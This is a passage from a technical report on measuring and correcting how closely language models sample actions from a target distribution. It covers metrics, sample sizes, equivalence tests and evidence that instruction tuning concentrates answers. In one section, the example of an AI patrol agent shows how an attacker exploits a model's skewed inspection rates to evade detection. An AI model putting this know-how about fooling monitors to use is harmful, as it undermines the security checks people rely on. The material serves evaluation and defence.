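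The correction improved agreement with people in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. One to ten example distributions were usually enough for nearly the full benefit. Among the five main models, the gain was about 20 points when the researchers estimated a distribution from five separate answers, but only about 5 when the model stated its distribution in numbers. Five answers can only give shares in steps of 0.2, so some of the larger gain may come from smoothing a crude estimate. The correction reduced agreement for some groups. Agreement fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand, while it rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa.

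Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained the models themselves. Their training set paired 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with the answer distributions of 22 groups. With p_H for the human shares and p_θ for the model's, training minimised the average of

Σ p_H(a) log [p_H(a) / p_θ(a)], summing over all answers a

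This penalises a model heavily for giving little probability to an answer that many people choose. Suh and colleagues measured the result by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the human distribution. On about 500 questions from other Pew surveys, training reduced the distance for the largest of four models from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. A uniform guess scored 0.178 and a fresh sample of people scored 0.031, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the best prompt and the fresh sample. The gains carried over to a different organisation's survey and to groups absent from the training data.

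The regression corrects an estimate but doesn't change how the model chooses, so it affects actions only if a program samples them from the corrected probabilities. Training changes the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, which changes the model's own choices.

Model predictions can also help to estimate the target. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the term "statistical calibration" for methods that correct such predictions against a human sample. Suppose a model predicts 70% agreement for a whole population and 68% for a sample of 200 people, of whom 60% actually agree. Subtracting the 8-point error from 70% gives an estimate of 62%. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports matching the precision of a conventional survey with about 10% fewer human responses, by asking more people the questions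 on which such corrections are least reliable. Because the predictions helped to set the target, the tester should not also use them as evidence that the model is close to it.

### Defining the actions

An action is what the software does, such as watching door 1, not the letter or word that triggers it. Foster separated the two by writing each task in 12 versions, covering every combination of three letter pairs, two ways of assigning the letters to actions, and two listing orders. Without this, a preference for the letter J or for the first option could look like a preference for an action.

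The list of actions has to cover everything that can happen, including a refusal. In an example from Suh and colleagues, "Refused" is a fifth answer option because some real respondents decline to answer. A model might also refuse because its training discourages it from playing a member of some group, and counting that as the simulated person's refusal would distort the result.

Invalid replies need a rule before testing begins. Jang and colleagues dropped answers they could not parse. Foster sorted invalid replies into four classes (wrong format, a letter that was not an option, refusal, and a reply cut off at the length limit) and drew replacements. For models run on local hardware, Foster kept a temperature setting only if at least 95% of an initial block of replies were valid. Both approaches measure choices only among valid replies, which is misleading if some choices produce more invalid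 replies than others. One of Foster's models hit the length limit in 285 of 3,024 replies, nearly all of them in versions of the game with a raised prize. Doubling the limit reduced this to 7 in 8,648.

If 5% of replies are invalid, they can use up a TV tolerance of 0.05. Suppose the guard's valid replies split exactly 75/25, matching the target. The TV is 0 if only valid replies are counted, but 0.05 if "no valid reply" counts as a third action with a target probability of 0. If nobody watches either door on nights without a valid reply, door 1 is unguarded 28.75% of the time and the thief can make 0.86 on average.

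Finally, the specification should state whether successive choices must be independent, meaning that earlier choices don't change the probability of the next one. The guard needs independence because a thief can exploit a pattern. When Foster asked for a rate of one half and showed the models their earlier choices, one model chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Independent draws would do that in about 12 of 48. Filling a quota this way could help an exam writer who wants equal numbers of As, Bs, Cs and Ds, if the order stays unpredictable.

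A model has to be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) compares many draws within one response with single draws in separate calls, and points out that draws from one response can't show whether a model can sample independently. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) notes that the two procedures give different results. A guard that gets a fresh prompt each night therefore needs to be tested with separate calls. If the guard sees its own record, the test prompts need to include that record.

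## Measuring the gap between the model's choices and the target

Once the tester has settled the target and the list of actions, the basic method is simple. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, send a model the same prompt many times, parse each reply into an action, count the actions and compare their shares with the target. A calibration needs an extra step at each end:

1. Fix the model version, settings, prompt, parser, number of calls and passing rule in advance. A tester who keeps adding calls until the result looks good gives a bad guard extra chances to pass.
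2. Make the calls independently, each in a fresh context and with a different random seed.
3. Parse every reply by the same rule. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, remove surrounding spaces, one pair of quotation marks and a final full stop, and reject the reply unless exactly one valid outcome remains.
4. Count the replies for each action, and count invalid replies separately.
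5. Compare the observed shares with the target.
6. State the uncertainty of the result.

Suppose a tester calls the guard 400 times, and it chooses door 1 352 times and door 2 the other 48. Its observed rate for door 1 is 0.88, against a target of 0.75.

### Counting choices or reading probabilities

If the action is one token and the model answers at once, the tester can read the probability of each action directly instead of estimating it from repeated calls. This takes one call, has no sampling noise, and can measure probabilities too small to show up in a count. For example, if the guard chose door 1 in all 200 calls, the tester could conclude only that its rate for door 2 is probably below 1.5%. Jang and colleagues often got the same answer in nearly all of 200 calls, so they also read the logits. On some targets the top two logits differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a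 million to one.

A reading can go wrong in several ways. The same word can appear as different tokens, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. This sum still leaves out replies that begin with another word. A provider may also reveal only the most probable tokens (Jang and colleagues could see only 20), and the probabilities it reports may not reflect the temperature at which the guard will run. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found that they often disagreed badly. A tester should therefore check readings against a count before relying on them.

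Reasoning changes what the reading means. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, follow the probability of each answer as the model reasons:

pₖ(a) = Pr(final answer is a | prompt and first k tokens of reasoning)

Before any reasoning, at k = 0, this is the action distribution. It shifts as the model writes. They call the model committed from the point where one answer's probability rises above some threshold, such as 0.8, and stays there until the reasoning ends. A tester who reads the answer token after the reasoning gets the last distribution in this series, which depends on everything the model has written.

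Suppose the guard's reasoning concludes in favor of door 1 in 88% of runs and door 2 in the rest, and its answer always matches. The probability of door 1, measured after the reasoning, will be close to 1 in most runs and close to 0 in the others, so no single measurement will be near 0.88. The average over many runs will be, but it is hardly more precise than counting the answers in those runs.

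Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model's probability for its wrong answer of 3 rose sharply as its reasoning approached that conclusion. They studied confidence that an answer is correct rather than calibration to a target distribution, but the mechanism is the same. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained a reliable indicator of correctness.

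Turning off reasoning lets the tester read the model's choice probabilities from the first token, but it also changes the test conditions. When Gu and colleagues turned it off in Qwen3, the model's bias grew, and it always answered 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. If the guard will reason in use, the tester has to let it reason during the test and count its final choices.

### Measures of distance

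Let p̂(a) be the observed share of action a, and τ(a) its target probability. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of |p̂(a) − τ(a)| over all actions, so the guard's TV is ½ × (0.13 + 0.13) = 0.13. TV is easy to interpret because it is also the largest gap between the observed share and the target probability for any set of actions. However, it ignores the size of an error relative to the target. An observed share of 0.02 against a target of 0.01 adds as much to TV as 0.51 against 0.50, although the first action happens twice as often as it should.

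**Kullback-Leibler divergence** (KL) compares ratios instead, so it is more sensitive to rare actions:

KL(p̂ ‖ τ) = Σ p̂(a) log [p̂(a)/τ(a)]

With natural logarithms, the guard's KL is 0.053. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.064, so anyone reporting KL has to state the order. KL becomes infinite if the model takes an action whose target probability is zero, which is one reason Jang and colleagues preferred TV. In the reverse order, it becomes infinite if the sample misses an action that the target includes. Even a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of missing an action with a 1% probability in 100 calls. KL also does not distinguish harmless rare errors from harmful ones.

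**Jensen-Shannon divergence** (JS) avoids the infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

JS(p̂, τ) = ½ KL(p̂ ‖ m) + ½ KL(τ ‖ m)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The guard's JS is 0.014. Near the target, JS shrinks roughly with the square of the error, so real errors can look negligible. If the guard's rate were 0.80, its JS would be only 0.0018. Misaki and Akiba report a JS of 0.117 for GPT-4o on a choice between two unequally likely options. A value that small can still reflect a large error, since a model that always chose the likelier option would get the same score against a 70/30 target.

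**Wasserstein-1 distance** takes account of how far apart the outcomes are, which matters for numbers and ordered survey answers. With F for the cumulative distribution, the probability of a value of x or less, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* defines it as

W₁(p̂, τ) = ∫ |F_p̂(x) − F_τ(x)| dx

W₁ equals TV if the two doors count as one unit apart. For numbers, W₁ can understate errors between neighbouring values. If a model should choose uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100 but chooses uniformly from only the even ones, its W₁ is 0.5, which is small on a scale of 1 to 100. Its TV is also 0.5, which is half the maximum TV of 1.

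W₁ has no upper limit, so one extreme value can determine almost the entire score. Chandar Research Lab drew 1,000 samples per prompt and divided W₁ by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target. In one test, the target was a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so nearly all samples should have been between 0 and 4. One sample was of order 10³¹, which is valid because a Poisson variable can be any non-negative whole number. It raised the score to 1.4 × 10²⁸, and the score would have been almost the same if the other 999 samples had been perfect. One sample in 1,000 can change TV by at most 0.001. The lab summarised its results by the median across families of distributions, which kept most of these extreme values, but not all, from distorting the summary.

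The **chi-square test** asks whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. With n calls, its statistic is

X² = n Σ [p̂(a) − τ(a)]² / τ(a)

The guard's X² is 36. With two actions, a perfect sampler's X² would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of tests and would reach 36 in about two in a billion. X² depends on the number of calls as well as the size of the error. If the guard had chosen door 1 in 35 of 40 calls, almost the same rate, X² would be 3.3 and the test would not reject the target. For the same reason, the p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ that Gu and colleagues report for random digits rule out chance but do not measure how large the error is. The test is also unreliable when an action's expected count is very small, and it can't be used if an action's target probability is zero. For continuous outcomes, researchers often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions.

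None of these measures depends on the order of the choices, so the guard that repeats a fixed four-night pattern would get a perfect score on all of them. If the guard will see its own record, the tester should also compare how often it chooses door 1 after a night at door 1 with how often it does so after a night at door 2. Both rates should be 0.75. Gu and colleagues used a more general check, the correlation between choices a given number of steps apart. When a Gemini model could see all its earlier numbers, its overall distribution was fairly accurate, but it tended to avoid repeating recent values.

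### Allowing for chance with excess TV

Even a perfect sampler rarely matches the target exactly. If the guard's true rate were 0.75, the standard error of its observed rate over 400 calls would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.022

Even a perfect sampler would differ from the target by an average of about 0.8 standard errors in either direction, giving it a TV of about 0.017. Arabi and colleagues subtract this baseline from the measured TV to get **excess TV**. The guard's excess TV is 0.13 − 0.017, or about 0.11.

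The baseline grows with the number of outcomes, because each observed share has its own random error. For n calls, a good approximation is

expected TV of a perfect sampler ≈ Σ √[τ(a)(1 − τ(a)) / (2πn)]

The approximation is less accurate when many outcomes are rare. Arabi and colleagues instead simulate 2,000 samples from the target and average their TV from it. The table gives the expected TV of a perfect sampler for three targets.

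| Target | 100 calls | 400 calls | 1,600 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, 75/25 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Ten equally likely outcomes | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| A hundred equally likely outcomes | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With 400 calls, a perfect sampler of numbers from 1 to 100 would have a TV of about 0.19. The guard's TV is lower, at 0.13, even though its rate is six standard errors from its target, so ranking the two by raw TV would put them in the wrong order. Excess TV is about 0 for the perfect sampler and 0.11 for the guard.

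Making more calls reduces the noise but doesn't reduce the model's own error. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* describes the expected W₁ of independent samples as a fixed mismatch plus noise proportional to 1/√n, so halving the noise takes four times as many calls. For targets with many rare outcomes, even thousands of calls may leave too much noise. Arabi and colleagues excluded targets on which a perfect sampler would still have a TV above 0.10 after 5,000 draws.

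Excess TV is useful for comparisons, but it can understate a model's true distance from the target. Chance raises the TV of a perfect sampler because a deviation in either direction counts as an error. But the guard's true rate is probably well above 0.75, so chance is about as likely to move the observed rate toward the target as away from it. The best estimate of the guard's true TV is therefore still 0.13.

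Excess TV can also be negative. For example, it would be −0.017 if the guard chose door 1 exactly 300 times in 400 calls. One such result can happen by luck, but a long series of them would suggest that the calls were not independent or that the guard was filling a quota.

### How many calls to make

The number of calls depends on what the tester needs to learn. To detect a shift of size d from a target rate t, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs about

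n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × t(1 − t) / d²

The 1.96 sets the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. For a shift of 0.05 from 0.75, n is about 590 calls. For a shift of 0.02, it is about 3,700.

Estimating the rate is a different task. For a 95% interval of plus or minus h, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × t(1 − t) / h²

For a rate near 0.75, an interval of ±0.03 requires about 800 calls. Jang and colleagues made 200 calls per condition, which would give about ±0.06, and Gu and colleagues made 1,024, which would give just under ±0.03.

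### Testing whether the guard is within tolerance

A chi-square test can fail to reject the target even when the guard is miscalibrated, especially with few calls. With 50 calls, the test would fail to reject the target about nine times in ten if the guard's true rate were 0.80.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 calls, the test would usually reject a guard whose true rate was 0.745, even though that rate is well within a tolerance of 0.05. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* uses a significance level of 1% instead of the usual 5% to avoid overreacting to minor deviations in samples of 1,000. This makes rejections rarer but doesn't specify how large a deviation is acceptable.

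An **equivalence test** assumes that the guard is outside its tolerance, and passes it only if the data rule this out. For a tolerance of 0.05, the tester runs two one-sided tests. One must reject a true rate of 0.70 or less, and the other a true rate of 0.80 or more. Running each at the 2.5% level is equivalent to requiring the whole 95% interval to lie between 0.70 and 0.80, the kind of rule Zhu and Zhang recommend. A guard outside the tolerance then has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. Many statisticians run each test at 5%, which corresponds to a 90% interval.

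The interval for the guard with 352 choices of door 1 runs from about 0.84 to 0.91, entirely above 0.80, so the guard is out of tolerance. If the interval had included 0.80, the result would have been inconclusive, and the tester would have needed a new, larger test.

A good guard can also fail to pass. With 400 calls, the 95% interval fits within the limits only if the guard chooses door 1 298 to 303 times, which a perfect guard would do in only about 27% of tests. A perfect guard needs about 790 calls for an 80% chance of passing, or about 640 with the 90% interval. A guard whose true rate is 0.73 needs about 1,700 calls with the 95% interval, because its rate is closer to the lower limit.

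Metrologists handle the same problem with a guard band (unrelated to the guard in the example). Slides from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission define it as the interval between the tolerance limit and the acceptance limit, which is the limit applied to the measured value. Without a guard band, results at the tolerance limit can carry a 50% risk of false acceptance, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) includes an example with limits on both sides and a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. Over 400 calls, that guard band would be about 0.043, so the observed rate would have to be between about 0.743 and 0.757, which is almost the same requirement as the equivalence test.

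With more than two actions, the tester needs an upper limit on the TV of the whole distribution. A slightly looser form of a bound that Misaki and Akiba use in their proofs gives, for m actions and n independent calls,

TV(π, τ) ≤ TV(p̂, τ) + √[ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where π is the model's true action distribution. For the security agent with four servers, 1,024 calls and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.052. Even a measured TV of 0 would then be too little evidence for a tolerance of 0.05. About 3,100 calls bring the term down to 0.03. This bound is cautious, and simulation can often give a tighter one.

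### What a calibration record must state

The international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, lists what a calibration certificate has to contain. A comparison of its editions by the US standards institute, NIST (2018), includes the conditions that influence the result, the uncertainty in the same units as the measurement, evidence of traceability and a statement of conformity. A record for the guard can cover the same points:

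| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, provider, temperature, token limits, reasoning on or off |
| Prompt | Full text, including the system prompt and any earlier turns |
| Calls | 400 separate calls, with dates and the method of seeding |
| Parser | Version, rule for invalid replies, and result of a check with a random number generator's choices |
| Target | Door 1 at 0.75 and door 2 at 0.25, derived from goods worth 3 and 1 |
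| Counts | Door 1: 352; door 2: 48; invalid: 0 |
| Distance | TV 0.13; excess TV 0.11 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for door 1 from 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Tolerance and passing rule | TV of 0.05; the whole 95% interval must lie between 0.70 and 0.80 |
| Result | Out of tolerance |
| Validity | These conditions only, with the date or event that ends the declared period |

The counts are essential because a distance alone doesn't show the direction of the error. A TV of 0.13 could mean a rate of 0.88 or, worse, 0.62. Anyone with the counts can calculate a different measure or apply a different tolerance. The tester should also keep the raw replies so that others can recount them if the parser turns out to be faulty.

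## How far uncorrected models miss their targets, and why

A first measurement usually shows that the model takes the action with the highest target probability almost every time. For example, a model playing a guard who should watch door 1 three nights in four would watch it nearly every night.

### One answer instead of a mixture

Jang and colleagues stated a target in the prompt and called GPT-4o 200 times for each target at temperature 1, asking for one answer per call.

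| Target | GPT-4o's answers | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | 98%, 2% and 1% (rounded) | 0.48 |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first option every time | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5, equally likely | One number 94% of the time | 0.74 |

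The target determined which answer GPT-4o gave, but not how often it gave it. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages in the 70/30 target, the model switched from A in all 200 calls to B in all 200. It also avoided the banned answers 2, 3 and 4, but did not split its answers between 1 and 5 as instructed.

A model that always gives the same answer a has a TV of 1 − τ(a). TV therefore rises down the table mainly because the later targets give less probability to any one answer, not because GPT-4o handled them worse.

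The stated target seems to have worked as a hint about the correct answer. With no target in the prompt, the logits of A and B differed by 6.5, or odds of about 670 to 1. Adding the 70/30 target should have reduced the difference to 0.85, the logarithm of 0.7/0.3. Instead it rose to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1.

Requests for a random choice gave similar results. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls that asked for an integer from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls that asked for an integer from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model never gave it, but 37 made up 52% of the answers. The model could describe target distributions accurately in a single call, so it is unlikely that these results came from misunderstanding the request.

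### The response curve

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, varying p in small increments and making 100 calls at each value. A calibrated model's rate of 1s, plotted against p, would form a straight diagonal line. All eight models instead produced something close to a step, with almost no 1s when p was below 0.5 and almost all 1s when it was above. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls at p = 0.45, and even a request for 49% produced almost none. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting available, did not remove the step.

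This makes the error hard to correct by the metrological method. A thermometer's owner can correct its readings because it gives a different one at each temperature. A guard with a step-shaped curve watches door 1 at a rate near 0 or near 1 for almost any requested rate, so asking for 0.6 or 0.9 instead of 0.75 would not change how often it watches that door.

The step describes the results less accurately when there are more than two options. Yang and Zhang also asked for "0", "1" and "2" with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Across five models, the rate of "0" ranged from 0% to 100%, so some models hardly ever gave the answer that should have been most common.

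Other prompts required the model to work out the probability itself. In one, a fragment of RNA matched genes A and B equally well, and the counts of earlier fragments implied that A should get 40% of such cases. All five models worked out the 40% but almost never chose A. In a coin-matching game, the response curves of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were again steps, while those of the other three models were wrong in other ways. A tester therefore can't assume that a response curve measured with an abstract prompt will hold for the guard's real prompt.

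Asking for several answers in one response brought the average closer to the target, but the answers were not independent. With ten answers per response, the first still followed the step, and later ones tended to compensate for earlier ones. At p = 0.15, ten independent answers would include exactly one "1" about 35% of the time and none about 20% of the time. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" much more often than that, and Qwen 3 gave none in almost every run.

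### Numbers in the surrounding text

Sometimes the prompt describes a situation that implies the probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* tested this with sentences in which someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of, for example, 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The next word should be "red" with probability 99/197, or 50.3%. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

A story can reasonably continue with either colour, so it is debatable whether a model should match the ratio when nobody has asked it to. But the prompts for the instruction-tuned models did ask for this, and the models still missed by a wide margin. The study's distance measure is √2 times TV when all the probability is on two options. Converted to TV, some average results on the marble problems are:

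| Method | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Always choose the more numerous colour | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5, the best of 12 models | 0.21 |
| Give the more numerous colour 70%, whatever the numbers | 0.11 |

The 70% rule beat every model, even though it ignores how large the difference between the numbers is. On longer word problems, such as one asking which species of tree lightning strikes in a mixed grove, no model did better than always choosing the more numerous option.

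The order of the options also affected the choice. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* reports that GPT-4o-mini often chose the first option and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of the numbers. The effect could depend on the words used. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more numerous colour when "white" came first in the prompt, but the first colour when "white" came second.

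### When the target favours no action

If all the actions should be equally likely, the target gives the model no reason to choose one over another, so other features of the prompt can influence the choice. Gu and colleagues asked two Qwen3 and two Gemini models for random digits, random numbers between 0 and 1, and draws from a normal distribution. In all 12 combinations of model and task, goodness-of-fit tests rejected the hypothesis that the outputs followed the target distribution (p ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴²).

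Gu and colleagues also found that the order in which actions were listed affected a model's choices. When the list was "left, right, up, down, fire", the model mostly chose "up". When it was "up, down, left, right, fire", the model mostly chose "left" and "right". "Up" was third in the first list and "left" was third in the second, so an action's position probably mattered more than the word itself.

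Yang and Zhang found strong word preferences when two options each had a 50% target. Averaged over both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. But when they lowered the target for the word listed first to 49%, the model chose the other word every time, for all 11 pairs. Stated percentages overrode word and position preferences in their prompts, whereas marble counts often failed to override word order for GPT-4o-mini in the other study. The studies used different models and prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A model that does not choose a word at 49% may still strongly favour it at 50%, so a tied target is a more sensitive test for this bias.

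The patrol agent from Gu and colleagues' study shows how much such a bias can help an attacker. The prompt specified an equal chance of inspection for each of the four servers, so the model did not have to work out the strategy. The attacker's success rate is 1 minus the lowest inspection rate. Since the four rates add up to 1, the lowest can't be more than 1/4, and only uniform inspection holds the attacker to 75%. Over 1,024 calls, chance alone would raise the estimated success rate against a perfect sampler to about 77%.

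The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%. An attacker who chose D would be caught about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in four if the model were equally likely to inspect each server.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's TV from the uniform target is 0.50, but a much lower TV could be just as harmful. An agent that inspected three servers equally often and never inspected the fourth would have a TV of only 0.25, yet the attacker would always succeed by attacking the fourth. The agent's owner should set a minimum inspection rate for each server as well as a limit on TV.

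### Which models researchers have tested

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models. The table gives each model's most common answer to a request for a random integer from 1 to 100, and its average TV over five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three distributions over five options. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Model | Most common integer | Average TV |
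|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 0.52 |
| *Always a likeliest answer* | – | 0.54 |
| *Perfect sampler* | any (about 3%) | 0.04 |

GPT-5.4's outputs were the least concentrated but still far from calibrated. Its 200 random integers covered only 59 of the 100 possible values, while a perfect sampler would cover about 87. On the 70/30 target its TV was 0.13, which would put the guard well outside a tolerance of 0.05.

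*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of distributions with 448 sampling tasks. A model passes a task if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 100 answers does not reject the target at a threshold of p = 0.0001, which is lenient for such a small sample. Even the best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed only 32.6% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.4 here but worse in Jang and colleagues' tests, so a model's rank depends on the tasks.

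Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-2B, which can run on a single graphics card, passed 17.7% of the tasks, while the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family passed 3.4%. The main results are for models with reasoning turned off. Abaskohi and colleagues turned it on for four models and found gains of 1 to 4 percentage points for three and no gain for the fourth.

Some models come close to uniform on some requests. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for random integers from −10 to 10. Kimi-k2.5 was nearly uniform when prompted in English but gave a single answer when prompted in Chinese. Most models were also close to uniform when choosing a four-digit PIN. A good or bad result on one prompt therefore does not prove that a model will do as well or as badly on others.

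None of these studies covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in December 2026. The results for earlier models are a reason to expect similar failures in the newer ones, but a tester would have to measure them to find out.

### What post-training changes

Base models usually come closer to their targets than the instruction-tuned models made from them. Jang and colleagues compared three pairs on the same five targets, again with 200 calls for each.

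| Model family | Base: average TV | Instruction-tuned: average TV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On every target, the tuned Qwen model had the same TV as a model that always gives one of the most likely answers. The base models also sampled poorly, with an average TV about five times that of a perfect sampler, so post-training appears to worsen an existing weakness.

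The tuned Llama model was an exception on the 70/30 target, with a TV of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for its base. But its TV on the fair coin was 0.41, meaning it gave one side about 91% of the time, so a tester who tried only the 70/30 target would have wrongly concluded that it could sample.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* made a similar comparison but avoided sampling error by calculating the probability of every integer from the model's token probabilities. For a random integer from 1 to 30, the tuned model was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. TV rose from 0.063 to 0.520 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for gemma-3-4b, which gave 17 with probability 0.9996. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 typically changed TV by 0.035, so the decoding settings explain little of the concentration.

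The favourite numbers are harder to explain. Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour numbers such as 42 because these are common in the training data. If frequency in the pretraining data were the whole explanation, a base model should already favour the same number as its tuned version. But the base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less often than a uniform sampler would. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, while its tuned version gave 15 with probability 0.993 and almost never gave 17.

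Tuned models also avoid numbers that look too neat. When the range was 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 at about 92% of the uniform rate, while tuned models hardly ever gave them. Tuned models also almost never gave the lowest or highest number in the range. Post-training may favour answers that look random individually, even though they are highly predictable over many calls.

### Evidence about the cause

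These comparisons alone do not show that post-training caused the difference, because the prompts also differed. Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples, while the tuned models got only the instruction in their usual chat format. Three further experiments narrow down the cause.

One used OLMo-2, whose developers released the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

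| OLMo-2 after | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.442 |

TV rose at every stage. The last increase, 0.031, is small enough that chance could explain much of it, although a second random seed gave the same ordering. Yang and Zhang propose that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer produced or amplified the problem. This training may contribute, but OLMo-2's error had already grown after SFT, before that stage began. The tuned Mistral model also shows a large gap, and its published description mentions no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

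Another experiment tested whether further training of any kind would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen model and then had more pretraining on trillions of tokens, without instruction tuning. Its average TV was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. More training alone therefore doesn't cause the failure. But instruction tuning differs from Qwen2.5-Coder's extra training in both data and objective, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

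The strongest evidence comes from changing the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, while keeping the prompt fixed. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the tuning update, then added a fraction α of it back to the base:

θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 makes the update a quarter larger than the developers' own. Every version got the same prompt with three worked examples.

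| α | OLMo-2, base to SFT: average TV | Qwen2.5, base to instruct: average TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Only the weights changed, so the tuning update must have caused the increase in these two cases. The update accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the Qwen models in the earlier comparison, where the prompts also differed. The average probability of Qwen's most likely answer rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.85 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 1.25. If enlarging the update had simply damaged the model, its answers would more likely have become scattered.

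This establishes the effect of the whole update, but not which part of it is responsible. The OLMo-2 stages are cumulative, so the rise after DPO shows DPO's effect on a model that had already been through SFT, and its effect on the base model might have been different. The experiment also covers only two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Jang and colleagues had no matching base versions of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the link with post-training in those models is an inference from smaller ones.

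It is also unclear why the update has this effect. Jang and colleagues point to the incentive, described earlier, to put all the probability on the best answer. That could explain the effect of reinforcement learning, but SFT uses no rewards. One possibility is that SFT data usually contain only one response to each prompt, so the model is not trained on different answers to the same request for a mixture. Testing this would require training copies of one base model on data that differ only in how varied the responses are. Isolating the effect of each training stage would require applying that stage alone to the same base model.

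## Correcting the probabilities through instructions, random seeds and decoding settings

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change its settings, its prompt or the program around it. For example, the guard in the calibration record watched door 1 in 352 of 400 calls, a rate of 0.88 that has to come down to 0.75. Several adjustments might lower the rate, and the tester has to measure the guard again after any of them.

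| Correction | Access it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature | The temperature setting, which some reasoning models lock | No extra tokens, but more invalid replies |
| Reword the instruction | The prompt | A few tokens per call |
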